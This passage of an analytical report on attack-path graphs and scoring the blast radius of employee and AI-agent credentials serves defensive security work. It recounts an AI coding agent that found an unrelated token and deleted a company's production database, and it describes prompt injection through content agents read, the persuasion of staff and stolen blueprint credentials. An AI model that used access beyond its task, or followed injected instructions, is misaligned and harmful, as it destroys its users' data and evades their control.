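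This is good evidence that choke points can exist in a real network and that looking at the whole graph helps to find them. But it comes from eight and a half days in March 2007 at a single organisation, because few will share what amounts to a map for breaking into them. Dunagan and colleagues also scored the cuts by nearly the same measure that Heat-ray was built to improve, and a machine that could still reach 900 others passed, even if one of those was a domain controller. The results come from deleting edges in the graph, not from attacking a repaired network.

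### Finding the best set of edges

Zhang and colleagues study almost exactly the concentration measure defined above. Their problem is to disconnect as many starting points as possible from the target by removing at most b edges. This is easy for one edge, since software can remove each edge in turn and repeat the search. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Choosing ten edges from a million gives about 3 × 10^53 possible sets, far too many to compare one by one.

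Guo and colleagues had studied a related problem, in which the defender removes edges to make intruders' shortest paths as long as possible. They proved that it is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of edges removed, even when all paths are short. Roughly, this means limiting the company to a few repairs, each removing an edge, is not enough to make any known algorithm fast.

The problem becomes manageable if the number of entry points is also small. The algorithm takes one entry point and finds its shortest path to the administrator account. The defender can either remove an edge on that path or leave the entry point as useful to intruders as before. The algorithm tries each of these choices, then moves on. Guo and colleagues also developed faster methods for graphs that are close to trees, and tested them on simulated networks of up to 5,997 nodes.

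Zhang and colleagues' method can be stopped at any time and still give a usable answer, which helps during an emergency. They gave it 60 seconds on each of four simulated Windows networks. The last column of the table shows results for an earlier method that tries to lengthen shortest paths.

| Starting points in the network | Disconnected by 5 removals | Disconnected by 10 removals | Disconnected by 10 removals that lengthen paths |
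|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | 37 | 52 | 18 |
| 1,091 | 37 | 52 | 9 |
| 2,061 | 42 | 58 | 21 |
| 4,868 | 38 | 54 | 6 |

On the largest network, ten removals disconnected only about 1% of the starting points. An exact solver did not finish that case within an hour, so a better set of ten may exist. Still, these networks show little sign of the dramatic choke points that vendors describe. The last column shows that lengthening intruders' paths is a poor substitute for blocking them.

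The contrast with Heat-ray's first round may come partly from how changes were counted. Heat-ray counted removing a group's rights on many machines as one change, while Zhang and colleagues counted every edge. An administrator can often remove hundreds of edges with one setting, so a company would learn more by measuring the fall in exposure per change than per edge. Simulated networks may also lack the careless practices that create choke points in real ones, such as using a script that logs in everywhere with the same powerful account.

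Other researchers look for good plans without trying to prove them optimal. *Hardening Active Directory Graphs via Evolutionary Diversity Optimization-based Policies* (Goel, Ward and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary search, which keeps a varied pool of plans and repeatedly alters the promising ones. Ngo describes the intruder in this line of work as trying another edge when one fails, which is more realistic than committing to a single shortest path.

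Most of these methods require knowing in advance which edges the company can remove. Ngo's recent methods instead rely on the administrator's answers, as Heat-ray did. In one design, the software shows the administrator a complete attack path, and the administrator chooses which edge to remove. This repeats until no path remains or the software reaches its limit on questions. In another, the administrator answers a question about one edge, and the software applies the answer to all edges with similar features.

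Ngo proves that finding the strategy with the fewest expected questions is #P-hard in both designs. It is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems where finding even one can be difficult. In practice, Ngo uses approximations and strategies learned by trial and error.

### Watching the edges that have to stay

A company that can't remove an edge can still monitor it. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) counts monitoring as a way to block an edge, alongside revoking access. A company can also set up honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

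Betweenness is well suited to placing honeypots, as in Ngo's work. An intruder who can't recognise the decoys will probably follow a shortest path, so the defender should put them where they cover as many shortest paths as possible. If the intruder can recognise and avoid them, decoys help only by leaving fewer principals with a decoy-free route to tier zero, which is again a cut problem. Ngo chooses positions that work reasonably well against both kinds of intruder.

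The best positions also change as people log in and out. Ngo found that positions chosen from one snapshot of a network performed poorly as the network changed, so later versions choose them using many snapshots.

In *D2M*, Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020) also rank machines for monitoring. They used login records from three real networks, the largest with 14,813 machines, to test whether watching eight machines would catch a simulated intruder's next moves. A method that combined a machine's importance in the network with recent alerts from its neighbours generally did well, but on the smallest network, of 100 machines, all the methods performed about the same. One simulated intruder favoured machines with a high PageRank, a score for well-connected nodes, and one defence watched the machines with the highest PageRank, so some of the agreement between attack and defence was built into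 the test.

### 17,000 paths per choke point

SpecterOps' *See Your Enterprise Like an Attacker* reports that removing a single choke point eliminates more than 17,000 attack paths on average. The figure may be accurate, but it doesn't measure how much safer the customer is, because the number of paths can grow exponentially while the number of exposed principals hardly changes.

Suppose Dan gains a 15-stage route to T with a choice of two security groups at each stage, giving him 2^15 = 32,768 paths. If they all end with the same new edge into T, removing that edge severs those paths but disconnects only Dan, so exposure falls from 100% to 87.5%. If Dan has another route to T, exposure doesn't fall. Removing D → T from the original graph severs only seven paths but reduces exposure from 87.5% to zero.

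The total number of attack paths also matters. Zhang, Ward and colleagues (2023) put it in the billions for a typical medium-sized organisation, and 17,000 paths is 0.0017% of one billion.

SpecterOps also reports that its product has helped remediate hundreds of millions of paths. If it counted paths the same way, all its customers' repairs together would total fewer paths than one medium-sized organisation has. More likely it uses a narrower count, perhaps one path for each principal that can reach a finding. In that case, about 17,000 principals could reach the average choke point, which is much more impressive, although many of them might still have another way in. SpecterOps gives the figure without defining a path, so customers can't tell which count it used, but they could measure exposure before and after each cut instead.

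## Scoring an AI agent's credential

A company can run the same searches on an AI agent's credential as on an employee's password. Agents need extra preparation because much of their access comes from other people's logins, and because someone can direct an agent without holding its credential. The company first lists everything the agent can act with, then searches forward for what the agent can reach and backward for who can direct it.

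### What the agent can act with

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius as everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before the agent needs a new authorization. The things to check include credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, tokens that others have passed to the agent, and services that will act for it. Those services are easy to overlook. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a backup may still be able to send the request through a service that is. In one database incident, the same agent credential worked on both the live data and the backups, so a single mistake could affect both.

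The list should also include the sub-agents that the agent can direct and the servers that run its tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) treats both as potentially hostile and assumes that a tool server can use the full scope of any credential it holds. Under that assumption, an agent that passes a broad token to a tool server for one small job gives the server access to everything the token opens.

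In the example company, the helpdesk agent H has its own identity, no sub-agents, and one stored connection, which holds Mara's login. The graph records this connection as an edge from H to Mara, so the search can start from H alone. Starting from both H and Mara would find the same resources but shorten the path to the administrator role T from three edges to two. Either convention works if the company uses it for every agent.

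### Searching forward and backward

The forward search shows that H has no direct grant to any sensitive resource and is three edges from T. H can reach payroll and the customer database, which together hold 80% of the total value, before it reaches tier zero.

The backward search finds two people who can steer H, Alice and Bob. T also has an edge to H, because an administrator controls everything. Following that edge backward would add everyone who can reach T, including Carol, who has no access to the helpdesk agent. The backward search therefore leaves out T, just as the forward search stops at T.

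Text can steer an agent, so permissions alone don't show everyone who can steer it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a delegation graph, which records the authority available to the agent, and a provenance graph, which records where the content it reads came from. A tool appears in both, since the agent needs permission to use it and the tool's output may contain instructions. If H also read incoming email, anyone who could write to the helpdesk's address could try to steer it, even without an account at the company. For a worst-case score, the company should add an edge from those senders to H.

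### Whether using an agent means controlling it

So far, Alice and Bob have both had full control of H in the graph. Suppose the company limits Bob to asking H questions. Software outside the AI model checks Bob's requests and lets H look things up but not change anything.

Bob can still ask what a colleague earns, because Mara's login gives access to payroll. But Bob can no longer have H reset the deploy account's credential, so Bob has no path to the customer database or T. Bob's share of the value falls from 80% to 40%, and is now read-only. Six of the eight principals still have a path to T, so exposure falls from 87.5% to 75%.

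H's forward score stays the same because someone who steals H's own credential can still reach 80% of the value and take over the company. Only the backward result changes, from two people who can control H to one who can control it and one who can read through it.

If the restriction is only a sentence in H's instructions, Bob's edge should stay as it was. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that telling an agent to avoid a destructive option leaves the option reachable. Muruaga cites a public competition in which attackers made 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents through the material they read. All 13 leading models complied, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and somebody might notice them, but neither is a good reason to lower a worst-case score.

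Permission to edit an agent is stronger than permission to use it. Shamir notes that a co-author may be able to change an agent's instructions or tools while it keeps acting under someone else's identity. An editor can control the agent without tricking it, so a graph edge from editor to agent that represents full control is easy to justify.

The company can also narrow what H may do as Mara. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without limits, from several restricted kinds. A person can delegate only some actions or resources, or make the delegation valid only under certain conditions, such as on the company's own network. They can also set it to expire, require several people's approval, or limit how many times agents can pass it on.

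Mara's stored login is a full delegation. Suppose she replaces it with permission to reset the passwords of the four ordinary employees, which is all that a helpdesk agent seems to need. H can no longer act as Mara, so it loses payroll and its path through her to D. But if H sees the new passwords, it can reset Carol's and log in as her. It then has a new path to tier zero:

H → Carol → C → repository → D → T

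This path has five edges instead of three, and H now reaches 60% of the value instead of 80%. The narrower permission helps less than it appears to on the settings page. If the system sends each new password only to the employee's own phone, H never sees it and the path disappears. A company should repeat the forward search after restricting an agent, because the replacement permission can create new edges.

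### SpecterOps' extension for Microsoft agents

In July 2026, SpecterOps announced a BloodHound extension that maps many of these relationships in Microsoft's Entra identity system and in the Microsoft products where companies build agents. Shamir describes the "acts as" edge as one of the extension's most important features. It links an agent to the identity the agent uses when it connects to another service.

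The edge matters most when an agent uses maker-provided credentials, a stored login like the one H has from Mara. The software adds the edge only after confirming that the agent doesn't use the permissions of whoever is asking.

The identity a request runs under can change more than once. An agent may hand work to an automated workflow, which may start a second workflow with its own stored logins. By then, the requesting employee's permissions may have no effect on what happens. A reviewer who checked only the agent's connections would miss the later identities.

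Shamir also describes agents that don't require users to log in. Anyone with the link can talk to such an agent, and if it uses its maker's credentials, an anonymous user can reach resources that normally require an account. Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge.

Suppose the example company puts H on its public website so that employees who have forgotten their passwords can use it. Anyone on the internet now has a path to T, but tier-zero exposure stays at 87.5% because an anonymous visitor isn't one of the company's principals. Adding a single node for "anyone" would raise it only to 88.9%, or eight out of nine, so the company needs to record separately whether an anonymous caller can steer each agent.

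The extension makes these searches practical for a company with hundreds of Microsoft agents, but its coverage is incomplete. It includes agents built in Copilot Studio, for example, while support for those built in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry was still under development when the extension was announced. Shamir doesn't report how often customers have these paths. However, Microsoft has added controls to restrict both maker-provided credentials and anonymous access, so the settings are a practical concern.

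### One blueprint, many agents

Entra can create many agent identities from one template, called a blueprint. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), the blueprint also holds the credential for all of them. An intruder cannot take over an individual agent by adding a credential to it, because Entra does not allow separate credentials for individual agents. But anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential can act as every agent made from it.

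A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant (an organisation's own area of Entra), whereas an ordinary application has only one. If ten organisations use the same blueprint to its limit, one credential covers 2,500 agent identities. Each of those can also have a user account with a mailbox and access to Microsoft Teams, which would bring the total to 5,000 identities and accounts.

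Suppose a software supplier publishes a blueprint and its customers create agents from it. The supplier keeps the credential, so anyone who steals it gains access inside every customer's tenant. A customer's attack-path graph can show that an outside blueprint controls some of its agents, but it usually won't include the supplier's staff and machines. The backward search then stops at the edge of the customer's tenant and can't show which of those people or machines an attacker could use to reach the credential.

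Microsoft limits the damage by barring agents from some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator. Datadog Security Labs notes that agents can still hold others, such as the role that administers Exchange, Microsoft's email system. Agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint that don't appear on the agents themselves, so a company listing an agent's permissions has to check the blueprint too.

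If H and the coding agent C came from one blueprint, the blueprint's credential would reach everything that either agent can, which is 100% of the value. That credential would be four edges from T. H would still score 80% and C 60%. A company that scored only its agents would therefore miss the worst credential, so the blueprint needs its own row.

Dividing agents among several blueprints limits what one theft can reach, but not every score shows the benefit. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) examines how to divide services among separate credential issuers. For each credential, Taipale and Lainio multiply the total value of the services it can reach by the probability that someone compromises it, and add up the results.

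Suppose 100 agents, each worth one point, share a blueprint that has a 1% chance of compromise in a year. The blueprint adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the score. If the company instead uses four blueprints with 25 agents each, each with the same 1% chance, they add 4 × 0.01 × 25 = 1. The expected loss is the same, but the worst single theft now exposes 25 agents instead of 100.

Taipale and Lainio treat the worst single compromise as a secondary diagnostic, but a company that could survive losing 25 agents and not 100 should make it the main measure. In one of their tests, dividing services into as many as six groups reduced average expected impact by up to 36%, because a division can also change which credentials depend on which others. They made up the risk figures for that test, and their method doesn't estimate the chance of compromise. Few companies could say confidently whether an agent's credential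 has a 1% or a 10% chance of being stolen this year, a difference that would change the score tenfold.

### Scoring each resource

The value-weighted share needs a value for each resource, and Muruaga offers a formula for one. People rate the resource from 0 to 1 on three factors. Scope is how many people and systems it affects, irreversibility is how hard the damage would be to undo, and sensitivity is how confidential the data is. The default score is:

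score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

A calendar entry rated 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.14. The table lists Muruaga's five example resources and shows two other ways to combine the same ratings.

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Muruaga's default | Equal weights | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
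| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Sending external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.9 |

External email ranks above the customer record with the default weights and below it with equal weights. *SoK*, the survey of authorisation for AI agents, rates an action's risk by the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, irreversibility and scope. The last column follows this rule, and there the production database ranks below both external email and the customer record.

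Taking the highest rating keeps a low rating on one factor from hiding a disastrous one on another. But it gives an action that is terrible on one factor the same score as an action that is terrible on all three. Reach is just one factor in either formula. An agent that can send a single irreversible payment might deserve more attention than one that can read a thousand public pages.

*SoK* then divides trust by risk and permits an action automatically only if the result is high enough. In its example, an agent on a phone tries to buy tickets by tapping the screen faster than any human could. Low trust in the agent's plan brings the ratio down to 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2, so the system blocks the purchase. But the example rates the risk of payments at 0.9, and trust can't exceed 1. Even a perfectly trusted agent would score only 1.11, so no agent could ever make a payment by itself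 under this threshold.

### Budgets that shrink with delegation

The resource scores count against the risk budget that limits what Muruaga's agents can use. The budget starts at a ceiling for the session, and by default each delegation from one agent to another multiplies that ceiling by 0.7.

Suppose a session starts with a ceiling of 1 and nobody has spent anything. The first agent can use all five resources in the table. Its sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7, which leaves only the team document and the calendar entry. A further delegation lowers the ceiling to 0.49 but removes no resources. The next lowers it to 0.343, which leaves only the calendar entry. The set of usable resources can therefore stay the same from one delegation to the next, even though the default factor makes the ceiling strictly decreasing, as Muruaga writes.

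Muruaga's theorem that delegation can't enlarge this set doesn't depend on the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 weights or on the 0.7. It assumes narrowing permissions, a running record of spending, and the same resource scores for every agent in the chain. Muruaga tested the software in 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. This is good evidence that the software follows the rules, but it can't show that 0.72 is the right score for a customer record.

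The theorem also applies to only one delegation chain at a time. Suppose the first agent creates two sub-agents, each with a ceiling of 0.7. Each uses the team document and the calendar entry, spending 0.54. Both stay under their own ceilings, but together they spend 1.08, which exceeds the first agent's ceiling of 1. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem with a shopping task. A user authorises one purchase, the agent delegates to two others that may each buy one item, and the user ends up with two. To prevent this, the system has to keep a shared record and reserve part of the total before either sub-agent acts.

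### The Least Autonomy radii

Parisel also gives each agent a number called a radius, but it measures how widely the agent's permissions are spread. The calculation uses a tree of the company's structure, with the whole company at depth 0, its main divisions at depth 1 and so on down to individual resources. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest unit that contains both of their resources:

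distance = multiplier × 2^−(2d + 1)

Here d is the depth of that unit, and the multiplier ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. An agent's direct radius is the largest distance between any two actions it has permission to take. Its effective radius also includes the actions of other agents it can influence.

In Parisel's example, an agent in a fictional company can write to a rates feed and a queue. Both belong to Finance, at depth 2, and the multiplier is 1.75, so the agent's direct radius is 1.75/32, or about 0.055. A second agent reads the queue and can also read a signing key in Engineering. The first agent can influence the second through the queue, so its effective radius includes the distance between the feed and the key. The smallest unit containing both the feed and the key is Operations, at depth 1, so the first agent's effective radius is 1.75/8, or about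 0.22, four times its direct radius, with no change to its permissions.

Another agent in the example has only two permissions, to write audit evidence in Operations and to read legal records in the Corporate division. Only the whole company contains both, so the agent's radius is 1.75/2, or 0.875. That exceeds the example's limit of 0.5, even though the agent influences no other agent.

An agent with a thousand permissions inside one section of Finance, at depth 3, could score at most 2/128, or about 0.016. An agent that could only read and delete one customer database would score zero, because both actions are on the same resource. Parisel acknowledges this limitation and leaves the severity of different operations to future work.

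The radius can help a company find agents that span departments it wants to keep separate. It's a poor measure of the damage a stolen credential could do, and a small radius doesn't rule out dangerous combinations of agents. Two pairs of agents in the example stay within the radius limit of 0.5 but fail a separate check for collusion. In one pair, one agent can approve access that the other then uses.

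### Composite scores

Other proposals combine reach with other factors in a single score. *KYA* (2026), a paper on a system for controlling AI agents, starts each agent at 5 points and adds a maximum of 60 for data sensitivity, 30 for blast radius and 25 for the length of its delegation chain, plus points for other factors. Data sensitivity alone can therefore add more points than blast radius and delegation chain length combined, which add at most 55. Once an agent has received all 30 points for blast radius, further reach doesn't raise its score. The caps reflect a judgement about how much each factor matters, and another team could reasonably set them differently.

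*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 10 for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five factors:

score = (2 × instruction risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × blast radius + 2 × chaining) / 2.7

Instruction risk covers how easily someone could hijack the skill's instructions, and chaining covers what the skill could do when combined with other skills. A score of 7 or more results in a verdict of "malicious".

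*SkillVetBench* (2026) applies the formula to a skill called windows-control, which gets 3 for instruction risk, 2 for data sensitivity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for blast radius and 3 for chaining. Its score is 8.0, but would be 7.2 with a blast radius of 0 and 9.4 with the maximum of 3. All three scores give a verdict of "malicious", so the blast-radius rating doesn't affect the verdict. "Malicious" is also a strange label, because what a skill could do is weak evidence of what its maker intended.

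*SkillVetBench* describes the weights as a design choice, not fitted to data. Replacing them with equal weights changed the average score by less than 1%, and windows-control still scored 8.0. This shows only that the average depends little on the choice of weights. To validate the score, researchers would need to show that skills with higher scores go on to cause more harm.

Composite scores can also give weight to the wrong things. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on AI agents in banks, points out that if a score simply adds points for each tool, a long list of minor tools can dominate it. The paper groups tools by severity, caps the total, and proves that the number of tools alone can't move an agent into a higher risk tier. Even with the cap, counting tools would be a poor way to assess H, because all its dangerous access comes through one connection.

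Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate an agent's reach separately from its risk score. When an agent fails validation, their system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. Risk scores don't affect which agents are blocked. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked exactly the six downstream agents.

A single number makes sense when software has to decide immediately whether to let an agent act. Muruaga uses one to decide which actions need a person's approval, and suggests calibrating it by asking experts to rank actions and choosing weights that closely reproduce their ranking. The threshold should let fewer than 1% of actions through wrongly while keeping the burden of approvals below 15%. This would test the score against experts' opinions, which is weaker than testing it against real incidents but much better than leaving the weights unexamined.

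### A short vector of numbers

A company deciding which credentials to fix can skip the weights and report a few numbers side by side, as a vector. The table lists these numbers for the two agents in the example, and for H under each of the changes above.

| Credential | Direct sensitive grants | Value reached before tier zero | Edges to T | Who can steer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 80% | 3 | Alice, Bob |
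| H, with Bob limited to questions | 0 | 80% | 3 | Alice; Bob for reading only |
| H, on the public website | 0 | 80% | 3 | Anyone |
| H, limited to resetting staff passwords | 0 | 60% | 5 | Alice, Bob |
| C | 1 | 60% | 3 | Carol |
| A blueprint for H and C | 0 | 100% | 4 | Whoever manages the blueprint |

The first three rows have the same reach, so any score based on reach alone would treat them as equal. But putting H on the public website is far more dangerous than leaving it to Alice and Bob. The last column shows why, and it suggests a fix, which is to require a login. A composite score might rise when H is put on the website, but someone would have to examine the score's components to find out why.

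C's one direct grant is to the source repository. The value reached already includes the repository, so the company shouldn't add the column of direct grants to the other columns as a separate kind of harm.

Zhou and Zhang argue that tests of access control should count permissions that an agent never uses, and harmful effects that remain possible even though they didn't occur in the test. Another useful number is therefore the excess, the share of the total value that an agent can reach but doesn't need for its job. H needs neither payroll nor the customer database to do its job, so all of its 80% is excess. C needs the repository, which is worth 20% of the total, so 40 of its 60 percentage points are excess. The company could remove the excess without stopping either agent from working, if it can do so without creating new paths.

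A vector can often rank credentials without weights. H reaches more value than C, more people can steer it, and both are three edges from T. H is at least as dangerous as C on every measure, so it should come first.

The ranking is less clear if the company limits H to resetting staff passwords. H and C then both reach 60% of the value. C is closer to T, but two people can steer H directly, compared with one for C. In a similar situation, where an agent has to choose between plans that need different kinds of access, Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the trade-off instead of ranking the options. The company may not have to choose, because both agents now need the edge from the repository to D to reach T. Changing the deployment pipeline so that code in the repository can no longer run as D would block them both.

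## Does a reach score bound the harm an agent can do?

The helpdesk agent H reaches 80% of the example company's value before it reaches tier zero. If the company cut H's access until that score was low, it would like to conclude that H could no longer do much damage, whatever went wrong. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. An agent can affect only what it can reach.
2. The attack-path graph contains everything the agent can reach.
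3. The score ranks sets of reachable things by how much harm they allow.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. *SoK* points out that an agent with the same permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on the text it has been given.

*SoK* also proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its rules. The proof uses an agent instructed to run some other program and delete everything if that program ever finishes. Predicting what the agent will do then means predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish, which no general procedure can do. Predictions about one particular agent may still be possible, but the result is a good reason to prefer limits that don't depend on them. If H has no route of any kind to payroll, it can't leak salaries,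 however badly it behaves.

### What an agent can affect

The first premise is true by definition if "reach" covers everything the agent could come to affect by any means. But people usually mean only the access they know about, and an agent can find more while running.

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do this, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token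 to add and remove web domains, and Crane "had no idea" that it could also delete production data.

In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project and environment, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* objects that even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment. A token for changing production domains could therefore still have deleted production data.

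A list of the credentials that PocketOS had given the agent would have omitted this token. A graph would have shown the path only if it recorded which files the agent could read, which secrets those files held, and every action the token allowed on Railway. A graph based on the token's intended purpose would have linked it only to the domain settings.

Agents can also do harm through people. H has no path to the source repository before tier zero, but it could send Carol a message asking her to have the coding agent install an urgent "security fix". If the company adds an edge from H to Carol, H's share of the value rises from 80% to 100%. To be consistent, the company would need to add an edge from H to everyone who reads its messages, which could be the whole staff. Almost any agent that can send a message would then score near the maximum, so the score would be little help in choosing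 which agent to restrict.

The company can reasonably leave those edges out if it describes the result accurately, as what H can do without persuading anyone. It then needs a separate protection against persuasion, such as requiring two people to approve changes to the deployment pipeline.

Some harm occurs outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its models on real websites, including the submission of a sensitive form, with minimal real-world impact. A company's attack-path graph doesn't usually include other people's websites, so its agents' reach scores omit such harm.

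### Missing and false edges

The second premise requires a complete graph. The table shows how exposure would change if the data-collection software missed one edge of the example graph.

| Missed edge | Principals that appear to reach T | Measured exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 87.5% |
| Bob → H | 6 | 75% |
| C → repository | 5 | 62.5% |
| H → Mara | 4 | 50% |
| Mara → D | 3 | 37.5% |
| D → T | 0 | 0% |

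If the software misses D → T, the company gets a perfect score without having repaired anything. Choke points make a network easy to repair, but they also mean that missing a single connection can greatly distort its exposure score.

Blast radius and exposure are sensitive to different edges, so a company can't rely on one metric to reveal errors in the other. Omitting the edge D → T leaves Alice's share at 80%, because that figure excludes anything she can reach only through T. Omitting the edge from Mara to payroll halves Alice's share to 40% but leaves exposure at 87.5%.

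As long as the list of principals and the values stay the same, missing edges can only lower the measured exposure and blast radius, and false edges can only raise them. If a graph has both kinds of error, either figure could be too high or too low.

BloodHound's extension for Microsoft agents underestimates reach by design, because it omits some relationships until the software can verify them. Shamir lists several, including shared connections, permission to run certain workflows, and several links in Azure AI Foundry. Suppose Mara shares her stored connection with Dan, and the software doesn't record it. Dan still scores 0% and appears to have no path to T, but he can now do whatever Mara can do through that connection. If that includes everything Mara can do, as the example graph assumes for H, Dan's true share is 80% and the company's true exposure is 100%.

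Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if each edge has a defensible meaning. This is the right standard for a team that has to investigate every finding, but a company that wants an upper limit on harm has to include every possible edge until someone rules it out.

It can do both by calculating the score twice, once with only the confirmed edges and once with every plausible edge. Suppose the company hasn't confirmed that H can act as Mara, or that the coding agent C takes instructions from the wiki. Exposure is then between 50% and 100%. If an administrator confirms the edge from H to Mara, the range narrows to 87.5% to 100%. Even the higher figure leaves out any edge nobody thought of, and PocketOS's token would have been one.

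A reach score can also overstate actual reach. BloodHound can show that an account has administrator rights on a machine even when a firewall stops an intruder from connecting to it. Zero Networks' *Adversary Resilience Via Least Privilege Networking* (2020) reports that about 99% of BloodHound's paths were impractical in simulated networks where each machine could connect, on average, to less than 2% of the others. In one simulation with 5,000 machines, only 202 of 21,814 paths to a domain administrator were practical.

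Zero Networks sells software that restricts network access, and its result depends heavily on its simulation, which placed the permitted connections at random. If each connection has a 2% chance of being open, a path that needs just one of them has a 2% chance of being practical, so a figure near 99% follows almost directly from the set-up. Firewall rules in real companies aren't random. Someone who administers a server usually has a network route to it, so the connections an intruder needs are more likely to be open than in the simulation.

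The test also covered only the shortest paths, and Zero Networks acknowledges that longer practical ones may remain. Its published query discards any path with fewer than two computers. This excludes an intruder who is already on a machine where a domain administrator is logged in and can steal that login without moving to another machine.

Another of its simulations is more informative because it counts how many machines an infection could reach from each starting point. With 2% access, the total was 5% of the total on an unrestricted network. With 75% access, which Zero Networks considers more typical, the total was only slightly lower than on an unrestricted network.

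A score that ignores firewalls is too high, which is the safer error in an upper limit. A company that counts firewalls has to consider where else someone could use the credential. Zentera, another seller of network isolation, points out on its page *AI Agent Blast Radius* that a stolen reusable credential works wherever the attacker's own computers can connect. A firewall around H could therefore stop the agent from reaching a cloud database but fail to stop a thief who has copied H's key.

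### Exposure with uncertain edges

A company can also give each doubtful edge a probability. Suppose every edge in the example graph has a 0.9 chance of being real, independently of the others. Each exposed principal has only one path to T, so the chance that the path exists is 0.9 raised to the number of edges. This is 0.9 for D, 0.81 for Mara, 0.729 for each agent, and 0.6561 for each of Alice, Bob and Carol:

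expected exposure = 100 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.729 + 3 × 0.6561) / 8 = 64.2%

The 64.2% figure is an average, and true exposure could be quite different. There is a 43% chance that all the edges on these paths are real, which would make exposure 87.5%, and a 10% chance that D → T is not real, which would make it zero. There is a 57% chance that true exposure is above the average, so the average would be a poor upper limit.

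Treating missed edges as independent is also a convenient assumption. Software that can't detect agents' stored logins will miss all of them, so a company with a hundred agents like H could be missing a hundred edges for the same reason.

*Defending Active Directory* (2022) uses probabilities to describe whether an intruder's attempt to use an edge fails or is detected, not whether the edge exists. An attempt may fail, for example, because the password is strong. The intruder chooses the plan with the best chance of reaching a domain administrator, and the defender removes edges to minimise that chance.

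If 0.9 is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the average for the example company is still 64.2%, but an intruder can try again. With two independent attempts at each edge, the chance of getting across rises to 0.99 and the average rises to 84.9%. If 0.9 is instead the chance that the edge exists, further attempts make no difference. A company therefore needs to know which kind of probability it is using.

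### When more reach is not more harm

The third premise holds in some cases. H can reach Mara's account and everything Mara can reach, so H's worst case is at least as bad as Mara's, however the company values its resources. For the same reason, Alice's worst case is at least as bad as H's, and Carol's is at least as bad as C's. But H reaches payroll and C reaches the repository, so how the two agents compare depends on how much the company values each resource.

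Ranking agents by how many resources they can reach can put them in the wrong order of risk. Suppose one agent can only delete the customer database, while another can read a hundred routine memos through a chain of four edges. The first agent is far more dangerous, even though it reaches only one resource. Its lack of a longer path doesn't make it low-risk, because its direct permissions already allow the harmful action without taking over another account.

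Assigning values to resources helps, but summing those values is accurate only if the harms add up too. Suppose the customer database is valued at 10 and its only backup at 1. A credential that can delete both scores 11, only 10% more than one that can delete only the database. But the company might restore a deleted database from the backup in an afternoon, while losing both could put it out of business.

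PocketOS seemed to be in that position. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, and the most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. People were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings, so Crane spent a day reconstructing them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to a 27 April update quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

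A reach score doesn't measure how quickly an agent can do harm or how permanent the harm would be. Abdelwahab reports that Railway changed its API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours. A token with the same permissions can still reach everything it could before, so its reach score is unchanged, but a mistaken deletion is now much less harmful if someone notices it in time. A score that rates irreversibility, like Muruaga's, would reflect the change.

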